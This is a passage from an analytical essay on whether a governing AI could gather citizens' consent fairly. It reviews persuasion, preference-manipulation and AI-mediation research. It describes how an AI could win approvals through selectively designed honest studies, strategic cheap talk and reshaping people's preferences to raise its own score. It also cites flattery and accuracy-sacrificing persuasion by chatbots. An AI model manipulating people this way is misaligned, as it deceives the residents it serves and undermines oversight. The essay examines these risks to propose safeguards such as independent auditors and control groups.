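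Krier's further safeguards reduce refusal instead of lowering its cost. People who name high prices would pay a regular tax on the sums they claim, and a coalition that blocks a project would have to compensate everyone who would have gained from it. The tax discourages bluffing, but it also charges the widow who truly wouldn't sell for ten million. A resident who must pay to say no has lost the baseline that the participation constraint was meant to protect. Krier may be right that some local vetoes should go, but removing them changes people's rights and needs a political decision.

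The proposal therefore works much better for private deals than for public goods. Two neighbours lose about a sixth of the possible gain, and as Kang and Vondrák note, the losses vanish in markets with many buyers and sellers. A truck that can choose among fifty streets operates in something close to such a market. Shared goods such as a park or a clean river get harder to finance voluntarily as more people join the negotiation.

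One commenter on Krier's essay raised a further problem. Some friction is useful because the effort of overcoming it shows that people mean what they say. AI already lets applicants send hundreds of tailored CVs, which makes it harder for employers to tell who wants the job. Similarly, when a resident spends an evening at a hearing about a truck route, the council can see that she cares, and it would lose most of that evidence if an agent filed objections to every truck in the city for her.

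Unequal starting points would also remain. Krier acknowledges that someone must first decide whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet, and that the choice affects who ends up richer and which deals get made. A poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash that month. Krier would leave the initial rights to existing law and democratic politics, and subsidise agents for people who can't afford them. According to a comment the Cosmos Institute published with the essay, a world of contracts for everything may still favour whoever has the better agent, and agents could differ in intelligence more than people do. For matters such as the character of a neighbourhood, Krier proposes that agents switch from bidding to voting, with equal weight for rich and poor. Someone then has to decide which matters go to a vote, and the richest residents will disagree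 with the majority about that.

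## How can the AI ask without shaping the answers?

Whether residents bid, vote or refuse, they act on beliefs and wishes that the AI may have helped form. The AI that sets the road charge would also tell people what the charge would do and ask whether they want it, so it could steer their answer at each step.

The AI can shape answers by making *false statements*, such as claiming that a neighbouring city's charge cut asthma when it didn't. It can *select true information*, reporting that traffic there fell by a fifth but not that a dozen shops closed. Or it can *change what residents want*, perhaps by asking them every week how much they enjoyed their quiet street, until quiet matters more to them. A ban on lying would stop only the first of these, because the other two don't require saying anything untrue.

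### Winning approval with an honest study

Economists have worked out how much a speaker can gain from selection alone. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, as distinct from threats and payments, and concentrates on listeners who know how the information was produced and draw the right conclusions from it. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show that a speaker can exploit even these listeners. Their example involves a prosecutor and a judge, but its numbers fit the city just as well.

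Suppose the AI drafts 100 traffic policies, 30 of which would help the city, but nobody knows which 30. Residents approve a policy if they think it is at least 50% likely to help, and the AI wants as many approvals as possible. Without a study, each policy is only 30% likely to help, so residents reject them all. With a perfect study, they approve the 30 good ones.

The AI can win more approvals by designing a lenient study that returns "favourable" for every good policy and for 3 in 7 of the bad ones, so that 30 good and 30 bad policies pass. A policy with a favourable result is then exactly 50% likely to help, which is just enough for residents to approve it, so they approve all 60. The AI could not win more approvals with any other study, because at least half of the policies that residents approve must be good, and there are only 30 good ones.

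The AI has published its method and reported every result accurately, so it has deceived nobody. But if a bad policy harms residents as much as a good one helps them, the 30 bad policies cancel out the 30 good ones, and the residents are no better off than they would have been without the study. A perfect study would have given them the benefit of the good policies without the harm of the bad ones. So a rule that makes the AI disclose its methods isn't enough, and someone without a stake in the answer has to design the study.

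The example works only if the AI cannot hide or alter a result. The AI has an incentive to call the 40 failed policies favourable too. If it could do so unnoticed, residents would learn nothing from the word "favourable" and would go back to rejecting everything. Economists call such unverifiable claims *cheap talk*. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that listeners discount a biased adviser's claims but can still learn something from them if the bias is small.

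Suppose only the AI knows the best charge for the city, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8 euros. The AI always wants the council to set the charge 1 euro too high. If the council believed its exact figures, the AI would inflate them. It can credibly say at most "low" or "high". The council takes "low" to mean below 2 euros and sets 1 euro, and takes "high" to mean above 2 euros and sets 5 euros. When the best charge is exactly 2 euros, the AI wants 3, which is halfway between the council's two responses, so it has no reason to prefer either word. If the AI wanted the charge to be 2 euros or more too high, nothing it said would be credible.

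Making an AI's reports trustworthy can make it more powerful. If residents can't verify the reports, they protect themselves by ignoring them, and the AI gets none of its 100 policies approved. If an auditor guarantees that the AI reports its results accurately, the AI gets 60 approved, but the residents are no better off unless the auditor also controls how the AI designs its studies.

### Which of her preferences should count?

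In both models people's beliefs change but their wishes don't. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets wishes change too. At each step of its model, the world is in a state s and a person is in a state of mind θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI takes an action a, which may change both s and θ. Each state of mind has its own *reward function* R_θ, which scores the AI's actions by how much someone in that state of mind would like them. The same action can therefore score well under her earlier state of mind and badly under her later one, so the designer must decide which scores to add up.

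Scoring each step by the person's *current* preferences seems the most natural choice, but it can reward the AI for changing them. In the paper's example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores every further exposure at +100. Over three or more steps, the AI gets a higher total score by converting him. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a person who can change from one set of preferences to another but can't change back. If the AI could satisfy the second set better in the long run, it will always cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. A governing AI would have to plan decades ahead, and residents who had stopped caring about the city centre would be easier to please than residents who want it both cheap and empty.

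Using her *final* preferences takes into account that people often judge better in hindsight. But it ignores what she thought beforehand, so the AI can do anything to her as long as she approves afterwards. In Bob's case, even a single step is enough for the AI to gain by manipulating him. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them. They think this could help explain why chatbots flatter people.

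Judging the AI by a person's *initial* preferences seems safer, since it then gains nothing by changing what she wants. But people can have good reasons to change their minds, and an AI that serves their old preferences may keep them from doing so. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first asks him, it will keep him one. Fulfilling a preference may also make someone lose it. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that served his initial ambition would persuade him to become a poet and to remain one, however miserable he was.

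The paper tests five more objectives, and finds a fault in each.

| What the AI would serve | Fault |
|---|---|
| The preferences she would have had at each moment without the AI | It can't help her improve on these, and may still push her away from them, as with Derek |
| Her current preferences, provided the AI doesn't alter how they develop | It may be able to do little or nothing |
| Her current preferences, looking only one step ahead | Some manipulation pays at once, such as clickbait, and the AI becomes less capable |
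| The preferences that someone has picked as the correct ones | Somebody has to pick them, and serving them can still change her |
| Every set of preferences she could come to have, each of which must do at least as well as without the AI | If these preferences disagree enough, the AI may do nothing at all |

The requirement in the last row works like a participation constraint in which each person a resident might become can refuse. Just as one neighbour's objection can block a park, the possibility that a resident might one day become someone who objects can block a policy.

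Carroll and colleagues point out that we can't tell from the mathematics which influence is acceptable. If we keep Bob's numbers but change the story so that the AI is teaching him something he is glad to have learned, the same influence can look desirable. So citizens would have to choose which influence to allow, just as they have to choose the measure of welfare.

Later work has extended the problem more than it has solved it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences while interacting with an AI. If so, testing whether the AI satisfies people's stated wishes can't distinguish a system that respects them from one that has taught them what to want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) moves from one user to a population, and studies how closely an AI should follow people's values when these differ between groups and spread through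 social networks. A governing AI faces the population problem because a resident whose wishes it has changed may then change her neighbours' wishes.

### How persuasive present systems are

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with the position before and after the conversation. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when a model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

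Personal information helped surprisingly little in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, adding less than half a point to persuasion on average. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that the evidence conflicts, since a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues found that messages tailored to a reader's personality were significantly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave their models only each person's opinion, her reasons for it and some basic facts about her. A city's AI might know far more, so their result offers only weak reassurance.

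*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers randomly matched members of the public with a debater or an AI for a typed conversation, without telling them which. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders.

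The AI seems to have won by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. The residents in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example always judge evidence correctly, so the example may understate how much an AI could influence real residents.

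AI persuasion also affected behaviour. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the neutral chat, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by less than 7 pence. But when the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and a shorter follow-up found no remaining effect on donations.

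These participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about matters in which they had little at stake. A resident with a sick child may not change her mind so easily about access to the hospital. But she would deal with the city's AI for years, and no experiment has shown whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

### When the AI is only supposed to ask

The models in those experiments were used to persuade people. A governing AI collecting views would presumably have orders to stay neutral, so evidence about writing assistants and interviewers is more relevant.

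In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, which affected the opinions they expressed both in the post and in a survey afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this can happen. Participants accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had determined which ideas they saw. If the city's AI helped residents fill in a consultation form, it could influence them in the same way even if they approved every word.

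People's opinions may be easier to shift on subjects they have thought little about. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* reports an experiment with chatbots that leaned left or right without disclosing it. On obscure topics such as a wildlife law of 1900, participants' opinions tended to shift toward the chatbot's bias. Many of a governing AI's questions would be at least as obscure to most residents, who may never have thought about how to weight freight traffic on a ring road.

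An experiment with 2,243 American adults suggests that neutral questions may not be enough to keep an AI from shaping people's opinions. Some of them explained their views on immigration and tariffs to a chatbot, which could ask up to three follow-up questions, and others took a conventional survey. According to Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions*, people gave the chatbot more thoughtful answers, but explaining their reasons also seemed to polarise their opinions slightly. Geiecke and Jaravel (2025), however, claim that an AI interviewer which avoids leading questions also avoids priming people.

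Ordinary surveys have the same weakness. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Conversational Interviewing* that a fixed list of answers can suggest ideas to people. They instructed an AI to stay neutral while interviewing 571 people in Germany about migration, and the interviews brought out reasons that a long questionnaire would have missed. But everyone had the interview before answering the standard questions, so the study can't show whether the interview changed their answers. Before the study, the researchers tried a newer model with their existing instructions, but it lost focus and asked too many follow-up questions, so they kept the old one. A city would need to test its interviewer again whenever the underlying model changed.

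Revel and Pénigaud argue that the way someone asks for a preference always helps to shape it, so there may be no untouched opinion for an AI to discover. They discuss deliberative polls, which survey people again after they have studied an issue and debated it with others. These polls show what the public would think if it were better informed, which may differ from what it thinks now. Explaining the road charge to people can also change their minds, so a ban on all influence would rule that out. A more realistic aim is to make the influence visible and remove the AI's reasons to misuse it.

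### What each safeguard would catch

*Separating the body that asks from the body that benefits* removes the motive to shape the answers. An independent statistics office could write the questions, choose the interviewer and design the studies, and gain nothing from a yes. That would prevent the lenient study that won 60 approvals, but not accidental bias, because an office with no view about the charge could still buy a biased interviewer. If the office and the city use the same underlying model, they may share its bias. The office might also depend on the governing AI for its traffic figures.

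*Rival sources of information* work best against selection. Suppose a group that opposes everything the AI drafts can run its own studies, and residents see all the results. The AI can guarantee itself at least 30 approvals by commissioning a perfect study, and its opponents can hold it to 30 by doing the same, so neither side gains from a lenient study. This holds only if the rivals have opposed aims and equal access to the facts, and residents read both sides. Residents swayed by the number of claims might believe whoever talks most. Capping the length and speed of messages removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters, so a city could cap each side's messages, but residents would then learn less from each conversation.

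*Randomised wording* catches leading questions. An auditor could ask half the residents whether drivers should "pay to enter" and the other half whether they should "pay for clear roads". If 44 per cent say yes to the first and 58 per cent to the second, the city shouldn't treat either figure as consent. The auditor has to write and assign the versions, because an AI that improvises its questions for each resident could lead each one differently. But fixed wording makes an AI interview much less useful, and comparing the answers won't reveal the influence of anything the AI has told all residents.

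*Waiting periods* before a vote give persuasion time to wear off. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to one model remained after a month, so a month's wait would have removed about three fifths of it. The 2026 experiments imply a loss of about 85 per cent after ten months. However, the AI could renew the effect by talking to residents during the wait, so the rule would also need to set a period in which it may not talk to them. People also forget good arguments during a long wait, and some decisions may be too urgent for one.

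*Comparison with citizens who had no contact with the AI* can detect all three kinds of influence, because it measures any change in people's answers, however the AI caused it. The auditor picks residents at random for the AI to leave alone, then compares their answers with everyone else's. If about half the city approves of the charge, the auditor needs roughly 1,600 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point shift in approval, and nearly 10,000 for a two-point shift.

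A difference between the groups shows that the AI changed people's minds, but not whether it informed or manipulated them. One way to judge this is the test in *DeliberationBench* (2026), which checks whether conversations with an AI change opinions in the same direction as deliberative polls on the same proposals did, with a control group that chats about travel. The test assumes that deliberative polls change people's minds for the better, and a city would need a new poll for each new question.

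The comparison also becomes less reliable the longer the AI governs. Residents in the control group talk to their neighbours, read the same news and pay road charges that the AI set. After ten years, the auditor could still measure how one campaign changed opinion, but could no longer tell what residents would have wanted if the AI had never taken office, because its rule would have affected everyone.

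## What happened when AI systems gathered views or designed rules?

Researchers and companies have given AI systems parts of the job of governing, though no AI has yet spent ten years governing a city. One AI designed a rule for sharing out money. Others drafted statements that a group could agree on, or picked statements to represent a whole population. AI companies have also asked the public to help write the rules for their models. These trials differ most in whether anyone had to act on the result.

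### Who keeps the final say

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) offer a scale, the *Democracy Levels*, that measures how much power an authority has handed to a democratic process, meaning a way of deciding together in which the participants are equals at some essential stage. They wrote it mainly for AI companies and regulators, but it also fits a city with a governing AI.

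| Level | What the public process does | What this could mean in the city |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The AI writes the rules for road charges alone |
| L1 | Informs the authority | Residents send recommendations, and the AI decides what to make of them |
| L2 | Writes a complete decision, which stands unless the authority changes or vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand | The residents' rules take effect unless the AI can show that they fail a published test |
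| L3 | Makes a binding decision within its remit, if it is feasible | The AI must apply the residents' rules |
| L4 | Starts automatically when a set condition arises, and binds | Any proposal to raise the 8-euro cap triggers an assembly |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes run | Residents control the whole system of checks on the AI |

An AI ruler that consulted residents every week would still be at L1 if it could interpret their answers as it liked. But a higher level isn't always better, because a binding process commits everyone to a bad decision if it leaves people uninformed or can be captured by an organised group. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess the quality of the process, the authority's ability to bind itself, and the public's trust.

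They think the moral case for giving up power is stronger when a decision affects third parties, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the process. Most of a governing AI's decisions would meet all three conditions.

### A rule that learned to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues had an AI design a mechanism, then let people vote on it. In the three main experiments, nearly 4,800 people in Britain and the United States played an online investment game in groups of four.

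In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive the same smaller amount, such as 4 each, though in some groups everyone receives 10. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a referee divides it among the players.

The researchers began with three rules that correspond to familiar political positions. If the rich player puts in 5 of her 10 coins and the others each put in all 4 of theirs, the fund grows from 17 to 27.2 coins.

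| Rule | How it divides the fund | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 6.80 | 6.80 |
| Libertarian | 1.6 times what each player put in | 8.00 | 6.40 |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the fraction of her own coins that each player put in | 3.89 | 7.77 |

Each rule has a weakness. When everyone gets an equal share, a player gets back only 0.4 of each extra coin she puts in, so contributions fell from round to round. The libertarian rule encourages people to contribute but leaves the rich player rich. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player in the example gets back less than she put in, and in the experiment rich players contributed less when the others had less.

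The AI looked for a better rule in four steps.

1. The researchers trained neural networks on records of about 4,000 people's play, until the networks could imitate how people contribute. These networks served as virtual players.
2. They gave the virtual players a way of voting. In pilot games, people's votes depended mostly on their payouts relative to the coins they had received. If R is the sum of a player's payouts over ten rounds, each divided by the coins she received that round, the model gave her this chance of preferring rule A to rule B:

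   p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4(R_A − R_B)))

If rule A paid a player the equivalent of one extra round's coins in total, she would vote for it about 80 per cent of the time. The AI refereed thousands of simulated games and adjusted its rule by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to win more of these votes against a rival rule. New groups of people then played under the AI's rule and under rival rules. The researchers used the results to improve the virtual players, then repeated the process.

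The rule the AI found resembles the liberal egalitarian one, because it rewards players for the fraction of their coins they contribute. But it pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half.

Each group in the test played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, then voted. The AI's rule won 66 per cent of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 61 per cent against the libertarian one and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian one. In the most unequal groups it had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule. The AI's rule also won 62 per cent of the votes against human referees, former players who had about an hour's training and earned £2 for each vote they won.

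The vote was binding, but only for four more rounds. The rule was chosen as if by drawing one of the group's four ballots at random, so nobody could gain by voting dishonestly. A player could therefore end up under an AI's rule that she had voted against. That would be L3 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, though within a game whose options the researchers had chosen.

The researchers also trained another referee in the same way, but with virtual players that only maximised their own earnings instead of imitating people. In unequal groups, this referee paid mainly the three poorer players, who had enough votes to keep it in power. But the rich player soon stopped contributing, everyone earned less, and 57 per cent of players preferred the original AI's rule.

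The rich player was protected because she could always keep her 10 coins and the referee couldn't take them, so an AI seeking votes had to offer her something. A resident whose city taxes her income has much less protection, because she can work less but can't keep her earnings out of the city's fund. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that training an AI to win votes could favour a majority at a minority's expense. They suggest building protections for minorities into the AI's objective, as societies do in law.

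They also kept the AI's rule simple by giving the AI no memory. This let them draw the rule in full on a two-dimensional chart, and it meant the AI couldn't penalize a player for her earlier choices. Residents might reasonably want both features in a tax system, even if a more complicated rule would win more votes.

Koster and colleagues see their method as a way to develop policies, and would leave elected people to decide whether to adopt them. They reject the idea that their results support "AI government".

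### Tax planners without taxpayers

Later projects gave the planner's job to language models and replaced the human players with simulated ones. In *LLM Economist* (2025), one language model sets tax brackets for others that act as workers. When the society's rules stay fixed, the planner sets taxes close to those derived from economic theory. When the simulation adds elections, the workers choose a new planner by majority vote each tax year, after every candidate publishes its reasoning and a concrete tax schedule.

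In a simulated society of three workers, two kept electing each other. They held their own utility at around $8,000, while the third worker's was about a quarter lower. Publishing their reasons and schedules did not stop the two from exploiting the third. In another run, welfare rose sharply when an especially good policy appeared and drifted when a poor one won.

*TaxAgent* (2025) also tests a language model as a tax planner, and reports that the model made its simulated society more equal without substantially reducing productivity. Neither project changed real people's taxes, so neither has a place on the Democracy Levels scale.

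Simulations let researchers try thousands of tax schedules without hurting anyone, but the results are reliable only if the simulated taxpayers behave like real ones. For example, the AI that lost Koster and colleagues' vote had a policy that made sense for the players it had trained with but failed with human players. A language model playing a plumber might respond to a tax rise much as a plumber would, or it might respond the way people write about plumbers responding, and a city would need to test the schedule on real plumbers to find out which.

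### Drafting common ground

Designing a rule for sharing coins is easier when everyone wants more coins. On most public questions, people also disagree about the aim and have to find wording they could all accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI mediator built to help them find it, called the *Habermas Machine* after the philosopher who traces legitimate law to discussion among equals.

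More than 5,700 British adults took part, mostly in groups of five. They considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, but never spoke to each other. Each deliberation took about 15 minutes and went as follows.

1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. A language model drafted many candidate statements that might express the group's common ground.
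3. A second model predicted, from each person's opinion, how much she would like every candidate. The system turned these predictions into a ranking for each person.
4. The system combined the rankings as in an election and kept the top candidates.
5. The people ranked those candidates themselves, and the same voting rule picked a winner.
6. Everyone privately criticised the winner. The AI wrote revised statements, and the group voted again.

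The system combines rankings by the *Schulze method*, which compares candidates in pairs. A candidate that beats every other head to head wins, so bus lanes would win among the 100 residents described earlier. If the majorities form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares chains of victories. Each chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory, and one candidate ranks above another if the strongest chain from it to the other is stronger than any chain back. Near-identical candidates don't split the vote under this method, which matters when a language model writes the candidates and often produces near-duplicates.

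Arrow's theorem still applies, so how two statements rank against each other can depend on which others are on the list. The AI writes that list and then predicts which few statements deserve a human vote, so the group may never see a statement it would have chosen.

The researchers compared the AI with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and making one member of each the mediator, with a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The AI wrote longer statements, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. Independent judges found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at giving a fair summary or including the minority view. The human mediators had some training but weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the AI would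 outperform an experienced mediator.

The deliberation also brought people's views closer together. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously on a side rose from 23 to 39 per cent, while people who only read each other's opinions did not converge. Human mediators seemed to have a similar effect when their statements won, so mediation in general, rather than AI, may have caused the convergence.

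The minority made up 29 per cent of a group on average. The researchers measured how close each statement came to the majority's and the minority's opinions, and found that the first drafts gave the minority a weight of 29 per cent and the revised drafts 36 per cent. Yet people's own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The machine also ran an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to reflect the British population. Its members found common ground about as readily as the volunteers had, but they heard no expert evidence, and the machine can't check facts. The assembly gave them no power, because no policy depended on their statements.

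Several of the machine's creators later helped write *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), which examines what a larger version would require. Fair counting isn't enough if the second model predicts some people's preferences less accurately than others', which is likely for people who don't write in standard English. The paper compares this to a confusing ballot and suggests showing participants the model's predictions and letting them correct mistakes.

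Larger groups bring further problems. The original experiments never combined more than five opinions into one statement. A statement written to win approval from thousands may be bland and unobjectionable. It would also be hard to check whether a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions reflected what people wrote or included views the AI had made up. Tessler and colleagues therefore propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every stage.

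This makes the process easier to check but can distort the result. If every stage followed its majority, six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters could decide the outcome, which is 216 people out of 1,000. The machine gives minorities more weight than that, but nobody has shown that they would keep it through three rounds of merging.

Some critics object to the aim itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas did not make consensus the goal of deliberation. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues respond to the worry about consensus by saying that a group statement can set out a disagreement, and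 that people may endorse it because they found the process fair. This is a good answer when the statement only describes opinion, but if a city has to choose between a charge and no charge, it still has to decide after the disagreement has been described well.

*Habermolt* (2026) points to the more practical limit that people still have to read, write and come back. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them, but how well this works depends on how well a model can stand in for a citizen.

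### Representing people who don't agree

A city could also ask for several statements that together represent its residents, instead of one that satisfies everyone. Picking the most popular statements can leave minorities unrepresented. If 60 of 100 residents want a road charge, 20 want bus lanes and 20 want no change, the five statements with the most supporters may all come from people who want the charge.

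*Generative Social Choice* (2023), by Fish and colleagues, combines a language model with a voting rule to prevent this. The method takes people's written opinions and asks the model two kinds of question:

- *A discriminative query*: how much would this person agree with this statement?
- *A generative query*: which statement, out of everything anyone could write, would a group of a given size among these people like most?

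With 100 residents and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The generative query looks for a statement and a group of 20 residents for which the lowest rating in the group is as high as possible. The method adds that statement to the list, sets those 20 residents aside, and repeats the search with the other 80. If each camp likes only its own statements, three of the five will favour the charge, one bus lanes and one no change.

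Fish and colleagues prove that the result satisfies *balanced justified representation*: we can match each resident to one of the five statements, with 20 residents to each, so that no 20 residents share a justified complaint. A group of 20 would have such a complaint if, for some rating θ, they all rated the same omitted statement at least θ and each rated her own matched statement below θ.

Suppose 20 residents did have such a complaint. When the method first set one of them aside, all 20 were still available, so it could have chosen the missing statement for them, with a lowest rating of at least θ. It chose a different statement, so the lowest rating among that statement's 20 supporters must also have been at least θ. The resident it set aside was one of those supporters, so she rates her matched statement at θ or more and has no complaint, which contradicts the assumption.

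The proof assumes that the model answers both questions perfectly. In practice the model did not take enough account of how many people a statement had to satisfy, so, according to Revel and Pénigaud, the researchers had it draft statements from clusters and random samples of opinions instead.

A successor, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), gives a guarantee for imperfect models. It assigns each statement a size, such as its length, and limits the total size. Let β be the largest error in the predicted ratings, and δ the amount by which a generated statement's rating may fall short. Let γ be the fraction of the best available support that the generated statement wins, and μ the fraction of the size limit up to which the model searches reliably. The guarantee then rules out complaints only from groups that are 1/(γμ) times as large as before and prefer the missing statement by more than 2β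 + δ.

Suppose ratings run from 1 to 10, both rating errors are at most 1 point, the model achieves 80 per cent of the best available support, and cost isn't a problem. The guarantee then protects groups of 25 residents instead of 20, and only if the list falls more than 3 points short for them. A city could calculate its residents' protection if someone had measured the model's errors. But the formula requires a limit on the errors for every resident, and a citywide average could hide large errors about a small group.

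Revel and Pénigaud add that participants in the 2023 study liked statements from a single plain request to a language model about as much as those from the full method. The guarantee is still useful because an average rating can hide the residents it is meant for. If the 60 supporters of the charge love every statement and the others dislike them all, the average may still look respectable. But even a list that represents those other residents doesn't oblige anyone to do what they want.

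### When the public wrote rules for AI

AI companies have used similar methods on the question of how their own models should behave, where the companies hold the power. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI and judge one another's proposals. In this project, called *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic removed duplicates, adjusted the wording and trained a research model on the result. According to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, this model was less biased in some areas than one that followed the company's own principles.

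Ovadya and colleagues place the project at about L1. Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to help train a model it released, but the company chose which clause to use. Ovadya and colleagues argue that the same process could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set criteria in advance for changing or rejecting principles, and L3 if it had promised to adopt the outcome.

Anthropic has since consulted more people without giving them more power. Landemore, a political theorist who helps design citizens' assemblies, reports that over one week in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. But a small internal team, with input from the model and a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution for Claude that the company published in January 2026.

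In 2023, OpenAI funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways for the public to influence AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it led to nothing on the scale of OpenAI's reach. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, interviewed some of the teams and found that the teams shared several unspoken assumptions. Moats and Ganguly encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the industry. In its 2025 *collective alignment* work, OpenAI compared public views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI itself decided which changes to make, so this too was L1.

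Two examples from Meta show why a process's power and its quality need to be judged separately. Meta's Community Forums on AI tried to represent the public but only informed the company, which puts them at L1. Meta did not design its Oversight Board to represent the public, but the board regularly makes binding decisions about individual posts, which Ovadya and colleagues place at L4.

Landemore wants the companies to start a worldwide consultation through their chatbots immediately, followed by online deliberation among people and then by citizens' assemblies. The result would have moral weight but no legal force. She recognises that the chatbots might distort what people tell them, and cites an investigation by The Economist which found that models' values were often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries it compared. The later stages could correct this distortion,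 but only if the early draft doesn't become the default that later participants have to argue against.

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute doubts that collecting values and training them into a model can work at all. It argues that democracy consists of people continually adjusting to each other and changing their rules, which no fixed set of values can capture. It recommends AI that adjusts its behaviour according to what a community punishes. That would help a governing AI keep up with changing norms, but some groups are much better placed than others to punish behaviour they dislike, so the AI might learn mostly from them.

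### Small stakes and willing participants

The people who wrote opinions for the Habermas Machine had little reason to misstate them because no policy followed, but they would have a reason if a city acted on the resulting statements. The revised drafts gave minorities more than proportional weight, apparently because the minority had criticised the first draft. A shopkeeper who learned this would complain about every draft, even one he liked, and so would his opponents. The machine uses rankings partly to stop people from gaining influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel. But a model predicts those rankings from what people write, so people might still gain by choosing their words carefully. The final vote in Koster and colleagues' study removed the incentive to lie, but it involved only two rules and four players.

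Participants had also agreed to take part and could leave, so people who object to any role for AI in politics could easily avoid these studies. The results are weak evidence of how those people would respond to a binding decision. Koster and colleagues' players didn't know whether the referee was a person or an AI, and the researchers suspect that some would have preferred a human had they known. Voters might therefore reject an AI even if its tax rule was the most popular in a blind test.

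Human organisers chose the questions, the rival rules and the measure of success. The AI whose redistribution rule won the votes couldn't change the game or stay in charge after the last round, and it couldn't alter its rule during the test because the researchers had already fixed it. The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that AI can help people draft policies, but almost no evidence about how an AI would behave if it had the power to impose them.

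When lives depend on a rule, involving the public in writing it can take far longer than a 15-minute deliberation. Tessler and colleagues describe how Americans rewrote the formula for allocating donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, people questioned whether the existing system was fair to older and more urgent patients. Patients, doctors and advocates debated alternatives through many rounds of consultation. The process took 20 years and produced a formula that weighs ten factors. An AI mediator could have drafted compromises in seconds, but people on the waiting list would still have needed time to learn how each draft would affect them.

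## Can a model of a citizen speak for her?

An AI delegate would vote and bargain for a resident as she would if she had the time and knowledge to deal with every public question. She could override it at any time. In a city with a governing AI, delegates could give or refuse consent to thousands of decisions a year, far more than any resident could follow.

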